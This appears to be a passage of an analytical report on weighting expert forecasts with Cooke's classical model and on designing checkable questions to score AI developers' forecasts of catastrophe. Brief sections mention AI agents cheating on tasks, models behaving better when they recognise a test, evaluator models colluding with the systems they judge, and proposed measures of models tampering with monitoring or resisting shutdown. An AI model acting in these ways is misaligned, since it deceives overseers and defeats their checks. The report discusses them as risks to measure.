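The gain also varies a lot between panels. In a study of how well surgical procedures work, which Colson and Cooke call San Diego, the weighted pool scored less than half as well as the plain average on held-back seeds. In a study of errors by flight crews, it scored over seven times as well. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seeds explained such differences. The best predictor was the highest calibration score on the panel, which was only 0.03 in San Diego. Performance weights typically scored 1.5 times as well as the plain average when at least one expert's calibration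 score was above 0.05, and 1.1 times as well when none was.

Good experts are scarce enough for weighting to matter. Only 87 of the 320 experts in the 33 newer studies passed a calibration test at the 5% level. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. The proportion who passed hardly changed as the collection of studies grew. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports 133 passes among 516 experts.

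Performance weighting therefore often means relying on one person. Colson and Cooke found that a single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies with global weights, and in 13 with item weights. On held-back seed questions, performance weights had a larger advantage in the studies where one expert received all the weight (2.0 times) than in the others (1.4 times). Relying on one expert can thus work well by the method's own measure, but the result then depends heavily on having chosen the right one.

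### The Great Lakes study

In the study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, described earlier, only two of the nine experts received any weight. One had a calibration score of 0.45 and received 65% of the weight. The other scored 0.097 but gave narrower ranges, and received 35%. The next-best expert scored 0.0007. The plain average of all nine scored 0.044, just low enough to fail at the 5% level, while the weighted pool scored 0.93.

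Ignoring seven experts had little effect on the median estimates for the target questions. The main difference was that the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average. Using the weighted pool, Rothlisberger and colleagues put the yearly damage at $5 million for commercial fishing, $27 million for water users and $106 million for sport fishing. The sport fishing figure was very uncertain, with a 5% chance that the true loss was above $800 million. They left wildlife watching out of the total because the experts' ranges were too wide to be useful.

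The yearly total of $138 million was used in a policy comparison. Over 50 years, preventing further invasions would save the United States more than $1.45 billion, slightly more than the $1.41 billion that shippers would save by using the St. Lawrence Seaway. Even the most drastic option, closing the Seaway to ocean-going ships, would take 49 years to pay for itself. Because the medians were so similar, equal weights would probably have produced much the same result, with more uncertainty.

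This study's weights did much worse in cross-validation. On the full set of seeds, the weighted pool's combined score was about 14 times that of the plain average. When Colson and Cooke trained the weights on 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, the advantage was 2%. With 90% in the training set, the weighted pool did 19% worse than the plain average. The pool's high score on the full set is therefore weak evidence of how much the weights improved the answers to the target questions. Official figures could now test some of the forecasts for 2025, but estimates of how the lakes would have been without the invasive species can't be checked against observations.

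### Are some experts better, or only luckier?

Performance weights make sense only if experts who do well on some questions tend to do well on others. An expert might instead score well because of a good day or a lucky choice of seed questions. The statistician Kevin Wilson raised this worry in 2017, and Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke devised a test of it.

The test shuffles answers between experts. Suppose 15 experts have each answered ten seed questions. For each question, the analyst randomly assigns the 15 answers to 15 imaginary experts, one each, so every imaginary expert has ten answers from a mixture of people. The analyst then scores the imaginary experts in the usual way and repeats the shuffle 1,000 times. If the real experts differ only by luck, the real panel's scores should look like those of the shuffled panels.

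Luck alone usually does not explain why some experts on a panel score better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this on 49 studies by comparing each real panel with versions in which the answers were shuffled among the experts. A few bad misses are enough to ruin a calibration score, so spreading the bad answers around gives almost everybody a poor one. When the bad answers in the real panel belong to a few people, the others keep their high scores and the panel's average is higher. The real panel's average calibration score was above the median of its shuffled versions in 42 studies, and in the top 5% in 20. Luck alone would put about two or three studies in the top 5%, and the probability of 20 or more is below one in a trillion. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could still be a sufficient explanation in about a fifth of the panels.

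This is strong evidence that experts differ consistently across the seeds of one study, but it does not show why. Some experts may habitually give ranges that are too narrow, and they would repeatedly miss the true value even if they knew as much as their colleagues. One mistaken belief could also make an expert's answers to several related seeds wrong. Habitual overconfidence would probably affect the target questions too, but a mistaken belief might not.

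Cooke and colleagues argue that rejecting the luck hypothesis also rejects the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, but this does not follow. Even if experts differ in skill, ten seeds may be too few to show reliably who is better, and noisy weights could then do worse than a plain average. Only tests on held-back seeds can settle whether the weights help.

### Single best forecasts

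Many users want one number rather than a range. The classical model's weights don't depend on how close an expert's median is to the truth, so any improvement in the median's accuracy would be a side benefit.

Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of combining experts' estimates, using 570 forecasts from the 49 studies. The simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median. They describe this as a 65% improvement, though it means that the pool's error was 39% lower. Most of the gain came from averaging the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median, which can be done with equal weights. The typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 shows that the equal-weight pool's error was about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's.

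One example shows why averaging medians does so badly. A panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up. The medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights.

That larger gain is not available for a yes-or-no event such as an AI catastrophe. An expert's distribution for such an event is a single probability, so the plain average of the probabilities is already an average of distributions. Only the 13% gain is relevant, and it may be too high, since Cooke and colleagues do not describe holding back any seed questions for this comparison.

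Other results on medians are mixed. According to Colson and Cooke, Eggstaff and colleagues found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million forecasts on held-back seeds. Those forecasts came from splitting the same 62 studies in many different ways, so there were far fewer than 75 million independent tests. Cooke mentions a 1996 study at Delft by Rosland that found no significant difference between the two methods. In the study of Dutch office rents, the plain average's medians were slightly closer to the truth on the seeds, though its ranges were much worse calibrated.

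### Volcanoes, ice sheets and the targets that someone checked

Some of the best-known uses of the classical model concern natural hazards, where serious events are rare and decisions cannot wait for more data. In this respect they resemble AI catastrophe more than studies of rents or fishing do.

Scientists used the method on the Caribbean island of Montserrat to support decisions during a volcanic eruption that lasted, with interruptions, from 1995 into the 2010s. Cooke and Goossens list an early panel of 11 experts with eight seed questions. Performance weighting gave one expert all the weight. This produced a calibration score of 0.66, compared with 0.53 for the plain average, and more than twice the information. Decision-makers may not have relied on one person, however, because Aspinall, who worked on the Montserrat assessments, likes to leave every expert some weight. Cooke applied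 the optimised cut-off to Aspinall's data afterwards to make the studies comparable.

Those scores measure how the panel did on the seed questions, not whether it was right about the volcano. The later work on Montserrat does not fill the gap in the validation studies, because Colson and Cooke left it out. The same experts served on many of its panels, and the analysis needed independent panels.

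Forecasts of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level are even harder to check because they cover the rest of this century. In a study by Bamber and Aspinall, ten experts answered 11 seed questions. The performance-weighted pool's combined score on those questions was more than twice that of the plain average. But when Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the questions, the weighted pool scored 12% lower than the plain average.

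A second ice-sheet study in 2018 used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and its weights were unstable. Cooke and colleagues recomputed them for all 560 ways of leaving out three seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of them had all the weight in some versions and none in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate the particular set of weights that a study ends up with. Anyone using a single panel to make a single decision needs that particular set to be validated.

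Performance weights seem to do less well on natural hazards generally. Six of the 33 newer studies were about volcanoes, earthquakes and other tectonic hazards, or ice sheets. Performance weights did worse than the plain average on held-back seeds in three of those six, compared with four of the other 27. With so few studies, the difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to expect the method to do especially well on rare disasters.

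The Dutch office rents are the best-documented case in which somebody checked the target forecasts against outcomes. The seeds were 16 published rent indices for large cities, and the targets were rents on the investment firm's own properties. Cooke and Goossens collected the actual rents a year later. One of the half-split runs in Cooke's reply to Clemen appears to be this comparison, because the scores for its other half match those for the 16 indices. In that run, with weights set on the indices, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.35 on the actual rents, against 0.18 for the plain average, and four times as much information. Performance weights clearly did better, but the seeds and targets were both rents, and the answers to both were known within about a year.

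## Which checkable questions could be used to score AI developers?

The Dutch study could use rents to test forecasts of rents. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested as directly, because small AI catastrophes don't happen regularly enough to ask about each year. Developers can forecast many things that somebody will measure within a year or two, but each differs from a catastrophe in some important way.

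### What makes a good seed

Seed questions should come from the experts' own field. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) pass on advice from Quigley and colleagues, who distinguish domain questions, which come from the same field as the target and may use the same units, from adjacent questions, which are less closely related. Domain questions are better but can be harder to write. For AI, only questions about deaths or damage share the target's units. Questions about benchmark scores, which developers know most about, are adjacent.

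Seeds should also be close to the target. One way to judge closeness is by how far an answer would move forecasts of something nearer to the target. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried this in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It asked experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) for the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold. When they supposed that AI systems could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, their median estimates rose and converged, to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Beating humans at the day-long tasks in a test called RE-Bench would have given them little new information, since many already expected that by 2027. Results on long projects are therefore closer to the target than results on short tasks, although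 faster progress is still only a step towards a catastrophe.

Forecasters must be uncertain of the answers to seed questions, but developers know their unreleased models' scores months before anyone else. Individual experts can have the same problem. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, mention that several members of their forecasting panel skip questions on which they have inside information. Colson and Cooke suggest drawing seed questions from forthcoming reports, unpublished data and new breakdowns of existing data. An evaluator could follow this advice by running a test on every developer's models and withholding the results until every developer has submitted its forecasts.

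It is hard to write questions that resolve clearly. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. According to the institute's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A developer that had predicted early government action could fairly object to losing credit on that technicality.

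Williams and colleagues also report a preference for questions about the future over those about the past. An expert may half remember a past figure or look it up, and AI developers have tools that can find it in seconds.

### Capabilities

Questions about what AI systems can do are the easiest to write. For example:

> What is the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have published for any AI model by 31 December 2027, measured on the task set in use on 1 January 2027? Give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles in hours.

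Developers could be scored on a question about AI models' 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. METR's published measurements would resolve the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar question in spring 2026.

The main weakness of benchmark questions is that scores can approach the maximum, or the benchmark can change, before the question resolves. Murphy and colleagues' panel forecast the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026, so little uncertainty remains about the two later dates. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the problems change over time. After one model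 scored 33% on a single quarter's problems, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treated 33% as a minimum for the final answer, even though later sets might be harder. METR moved to new, harder tasks during 2026, which is why the sample question fixes the task set. If METR stopped using the old tasks, the analyst would have to pay for testing on them or drop the question.

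Not every model is run on every test, either. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The survey's RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. That figure came from one Google model on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that two rival models would have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

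Developers would also have to submit their forecasts on the same day, so that none of them has newer information than the others. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Anyone who answered in those three days had a large advantage over people who had answered earlier.

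### Danger thresholds

Many developers publish a safety framework that sets out levels of dangerous capability and the precautions that each level requires. They usually announce a model's level in its system card, a report on the model's tests that comes out with the model. A seed could ask whether a model will reach a new level:

> By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI publish a system card that gives a model a higher cybersecurity risk tier than it had given any model by 1 January 2027? The tiers are those defined in OpenAI's framework in force on 1 January 2027.

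OpenAI's system cards would resolve this question. The question is closer to the target than one about a benchmark score, because developers choose the tiers to mark abilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

The weakness is that OpenAI defines the tiers, decides which one a model is in and can change the definitions. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level in four areas. OpenAI did so in three: cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It removed the fourth, persuasion, from its framework in April, so that question had no answer. A tier can also reflect caution rather than capability. OpenAI first treated a model as having high biological capability in July 2025, as a precaution and without firm proof that the model met the definition. Forecasting that decision correctly takes some insight into OpenAI's policy as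 well as biology.

The question also has a yes-or-no answer, which the classical model in its usual form cannot use. The analyst could instead ask for the date of the crossing, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with government restrictions on releases, where the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. But the crossing may not happen in time to score the forecast. Suppose a developer's quantiles are mid-2027, mid-2028 and 2032, and no model has crossed the threshold by the end of 2028. The analyst then knows that the date falls after the median but not whether it falls after the 95% quantile, and so cannot assign it to a bin. The analyst can avoid this problem by asking for a count, such as the number of risk areas in which three named developers will report a higher tier during the year.

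### Incidents

Harm that has already happened is the nearest thing to a small catastrophe:

> How many people will die in the deadliest single incident of 2027 to which access to an AI system was a necessary or substantial contributing cause? Count deaths anywhere in the world up to 30 June 2028, and exclude military operations. Give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

No official body keeps this figure. Three reviewers with no ties to any developer would have to settle it from accident investigations, court records and news reports.

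The main weakness of incident questions is that reviewers would have to decide what AI caused, which would be their hardest job. If a man uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning that he could have planned with a library book, reasonable reviewers will disagree about whether AI caused it. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives a template meant to make such questions as precise as the contracts on betting markets. It specifies the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people covered, and the part that the AI model must have played. Abaluck's example is a biological incident that kills at least a million people within about a year of the release of a future OpenAI model without extra safeguards. The incident counts only if it would not have happened without access to the model, or if that access contributed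 substantially. Even with this test written down, reviewers will still disagree about cases like the poisoning.

Severity also needs an agreed scale. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces an automated dashboard that treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion as equivalent. At that rate, 50 deaths would correspond to $110 million, about 900 times less than the $100 billion in the panel's question. A cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage and killed nobody would far exceed the $110 million threshold but fall short of the panel's.

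Large incidents are also too rare to make good seeds. The median expert gave the 50-death event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. A seed that will probably resolve as "no" for several years does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones, so the sample question asks how bad the worst incident will be instead of whether it will exceed a high threshold.

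Questions about official loss figures are easier to settle. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, and will presumably report a figure for 2027. But this total covers all cybercrime, so a developer could forecast it well by studying fraud, without knowing anything about AI.

### Misbehaviour in outside tests

Seeds about loss of control can draw on outside tests of how often today's models misbehave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes how often AI agents cheat on tasks, with rates ranging from under 1% of runs for the best model to over 60% for the worst. A seed could use it:

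> On 31 December 2027, what will be the average cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker for the newest flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI? Count only the scenarios in use on 1 January 2027. Give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles in per cent.

The tracker would resolve the question. Unlike incident counts, it gives a rate that nobody has to argue about, and testers can repeat the same scenarios on every new model, which they can't do with accidents.

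However, models may behave differently in a test than elsewhere. A model that recognises the test may cheat less than it does in real work, and a developer may train its models on similar scenarios until the score improves. A low cheating rate could then mean either that models have become more honest or that the test no longer detects cheating, and a developer that forecast the rate correctly would be rewarded in both cases. Developers can also directly influence the outcome they are forecasting. Danger thresholds have the same problem, and any scoring scheme would have to deal with it.

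### What developers already forecast and report

A scheme would be easier to start if developers were already making suitable forecasts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring them. Developers that sign its safety chapter estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers have to explain their assumptions. They send it to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

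California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest models and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but the assessments don't have to include a probability. From 2027 the office is due to publish a yearly summary of incidents that doesn't name developers.

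Some system cards contain voluntary forecasts. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for deep research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, that it expected its models to cross the high-risk threshold for biology soon. Five months later, it began treating a model as high-risk in biology. The forecast looks good in hindsight, but an analyst cannot score it because "soon" is not a specific deadline and OpenAI gave no probability.

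| Source | What developers supply | Could an analyst score it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, tier timelines | Expected date of a model above the highest tier reached | Yes, if the developer states a probability distribution or says how likely its range is to be right |
| EU Code of Practice, incident reports | Facts about serious incidents | No, but the totals could resolve seeds if the AI Office published them |
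| SB 53, risk assessments | Summaries for a state office | No, unless a developer chooses to include probabilities |
| SB 53, incident reports | Facts about critical safety incidents | No, but the yearly summary could resolve a seed if it includes a count |
| Frameworks and system cards | Each model's risk tier and occasional expectations about later models | The tiers can resolve seeds, but the expectations usually lack a date or a probability |

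Developers therefore supply more answers to possible seed questions than forecasts of those answers. The EU timelines are the exception, and the AI Office could make them usable with a small change, by asking every signatory for the same three quantiles.

### A panel that already does this monthly

LEAP, the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, has been collecting forecasts about AI since June 2025. At least one of its first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert took 44 minutes to complete one. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons.

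Each question comes with background, past figures where they exist and the rules for resolving it. These rules can be detailed. For the FrontierMath question, Epoch AI's published scores determine the answer, and if Epoch AI stops publishing them, at least three experts from outside the panel decide. The rules also cover what happens if Epoch AI changes the problems or if a model has been trained on them.

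Panel members give a probability for an event and, in most cases, the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for a quantity. The institute scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Its quantile score penalises an overestimate at the 25% quantile three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, and does the reverse at the 75% quantile. Both are proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts, but Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top few can undo that incentive by encouraging extreme forecasts.

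The classical model could use these quartiles if the analyst set all four bin probabilities to 0.25, but the test would be much more lenient. In the earlier example, Developer C had 0, 1, 3 and 6 true answers in the four bins, which gave a calibration score of 0.00002 but would give 0.02 with quartiles. Quartiles also don't measure how a developer handles outcomes it considers unlikely, which is most of what matters for catastrophe. A scheme for developers should therefore ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles, even though people find them harder to state.

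When no data exist to resolve a question, the institute plans to ask panel members for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. In later surveys it may also score people by comparing their forecasts with one another's. Neither method would be safe for weighting developers, because a developer that correctly disagreed with everybody else would lose weight.

Even this careful design has produced bad questions. The institute dropped one about AI in schools after panel members read it in opposite ways. Another asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The first release of the white paper reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, and the institute later corrected the wording. The two differ because a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter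 of the panel to call it rapid.

A scheme for weighting developers can't use LEAP's records as they are, because LEAP's members answer as individuals and only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. People at leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Each developer would instead have to appoint a team to submit one official forecast per question. LEAP's most useful feature for this purpose is that the same people answer both checkable questions and questions about catastrophic risk. In 2026 the institute asked them for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it had already collected many forecasts from them that it can check.

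### Forecasts as a tripwire

Abaluck, an economist, would use checkable forecasts to decide which forecasters a regulator should trust, but developers would not do the forecasting. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on different AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of named disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the developer's current plans went ahead. If the combined estimate crossed a set limit, the regulator would pause development and send in human auditors. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

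The evaluators would have to prove themselves on more frequent events before anyone relied on them. Abaluck suggests starting with release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and changes in company valuations after a release. The evaluators would then move on to precursors of catastrophe, such as biosecurity failures short of disaster and models' success at persuading people to take costly actions. One suggested measure is how much an AI model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview sped up a small training task about 52-fold, compared with fourfold for a skilled person. On both sets of questions, the evaluators should beat superforecasters or prediction markets that lack inside information.

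This design has an advantage over scoring developers directly, because the evaluators gain nothing by making a company look safe. But it could also fail in new ways. Developers might hide information, and Abaluck proposes penalties for this up to criminal liability. The evaluators might collude with the systems they are judging, so the agency would not let developers know which AI models it was using.

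Abaluck wrote in June 2026 that the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. But all the disaster forecasts in Abaluck's plan are conditional, which means they ask what will happen if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the challenges that remain.

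Conditional forecasts also make the tripwire hard to validate. Suppose the evaluators estimate a 12% chance of a biological disaster if a company releases its next model, and the regulator blocks the release. Nobody will learn whether 12% was reasonable, because the model was not released. The regulator can check the evaluators only on the releases it allows, which are the ones they considered safest. Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, but otherwise leaves the tripwire's limit to separate analysis.

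### Twelve sample seeds

The 12 seeds below draw on all four kinds of question. They are ordered from furthest from catastrophe to nearest, based on how much more would have to go wrong before the outcome became a catastrophe, though other analysts could reasonably order them differently. The answer to every seed is a quantity, so the analyst can score all of them with the same three quantiles. Williams and colleagues cite Clemen's view that performance weights probably need more than ten seeds to work well, so 12 is near the minimum. The answers to several seeds would also tend to rise and fall together, which makes the set less informative than 12 independent seeds would be.

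The seeds generally get harder to resolve further down the list. Epoch AI can compute an index score without anyone's cooperation, while the last seed depends on three people's judgement of what caused a death. Seeds 4, 10 and 11 need an outside evaluator to run a fixed test before and after the forecasts, and someone has to pay for that.

| | Quantity to forecast for 2027 | Resolution source | Kind |
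|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | Epoch AI | Capability |
| 2 | Losses from cyber-enabled crime in the US | FBI annual report | Incident |
| 3 | Longest 80% time horizon on the tasks in use in January | METR | Capability |
| 4 | Best score on a fixed test of solving problems in virology experiments | Outside evaluator | Capability |
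| 5 | Largest speed-up that a model achieves on a fixed AI training task | System cards | Capability |
| 6 | Number of risk areas in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI report a higher tier | System cards | Threshold |
| 7 | Number of finished models that those three withhold from general release on safety grounds | Company announcements | Threshold |
| 8 | Average cheating rate of the three companies' newest flagship models | Gray Swan's tracker | Misbehaviour |
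| 9 | Number of critical safety incidents reported under SB 53 | California's yearly summary | Incident |
| 10 | Share of test runs in which the newest models tamper with their monitoring | Outside evaluator | Misbehaviour |
| 11 | Share of test runs in which the newest models resist being shut down | Outside evaluator | Misbehaviour |
| 12 | Deaths in the deadliest single incident to which AI substantially contributed | Three independent reviewers | Incident |

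## How well have developers and others forecast AI so far?

Developers have not yet answered a common set of seed questions like this one, so the most thoroughly scored forecasts of AI come from other people. Since 2022, academics, superforecasters and enthusiasts have forecast AI progress in tournaments and surveys, and enough questions have resolved to compare their records. Company leaders have also made many predictions, but rarely in a form that anyone can score.

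### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats ranging from AI to pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups' accuracy on those.

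Three of the questions concerned the best AI score on a benchmark: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth asked in which year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

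| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than even odds, but the experts were much less surprised. The product of the experts' four probabilities is 65 times the superforecasters' product, so likelihood weighting would give the experts over 98% of the weight.

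The classical model would separate the groups less sharply. If each benchmark figure is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, all three scores fall between the median and the 95% quantile for both groups. The olympiad question asked for the year of a medal. The actual year falls between the 5% quantile and the median for the experts, and below the 5% quantile for the superforecasters. The resulting calibration scores are 0.60 for the experts and 0.10 for the superforecasters.

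The experts scored well because of how one question was worded. They underestimated AI all four times, but three of the true answers were higher than they forecast and one, the olympiad date, was lower, so their errors look fairly balanced in the model. If the olympiad question had asked how many years before 2050 the medal would come, all four answers would fall in the same bin, and the experts would score 0.09, about the same as the superforecasters. An analyst who wants to detect a habit of underestimating AI should therefore word every seed question so that faster progress means a higher number.

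On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

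Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not significant. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms benefited from the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

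Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the assumption of no change, and no evidence that it beat the trend. Anyone scoring developers should therefore also score a trend line, as if it were another expert. A developer that can't beat it has shown little forecasting skill, even if it beats its rivals.

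### A survey of people who expected a lot

The 421 people who took the AI Digest's survey on 2025 had an outlook closer to that of developers. Most found the survey through the publication's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

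| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
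| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. This is much better than the tournament's record on AI, but the forecasts looked only one year ahead, and some people had an easier task than others. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, and the organisers updated some of their reference figures several weeks later. A forecast of 40% therefore took more foresight from someone who started from 2% than from someone who started from 24%.

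The Cybench forecasts were off partly because many respondents wrongly thought that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since such scores would attract scrutiny.

Respondents' forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were no better than answering 50% every time. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. These questions were more closely related to catastrophic risk than the benchmark questions, and respondents forecast them less accurately, but three questions are too few to establish a pattern.

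The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the companies were together earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But even with the right figure, a respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark progress and greatly underestimated revenue.

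### Forecasts overtaken since 2025

Many of LEAP's forecasts for 2026 are not due until the end of the year, but several are already certain to be too low, because they predict the highest value reached by then and the current record is already higher. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the percentage exaggerates the test's precision, but the forecasters' errors were not limited to this one small test.

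In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of just over three hours, which was above the public's median and close to the other two. The panel also forecast when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, but now they expected faster progress. A weight based on old answers can therefore penalise forecasters for a bias they have since corrected.

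The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033 (discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). Models had roughly matched superforecasters by July 2026, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, their lead was too small to rule out chance, so the question remains open.

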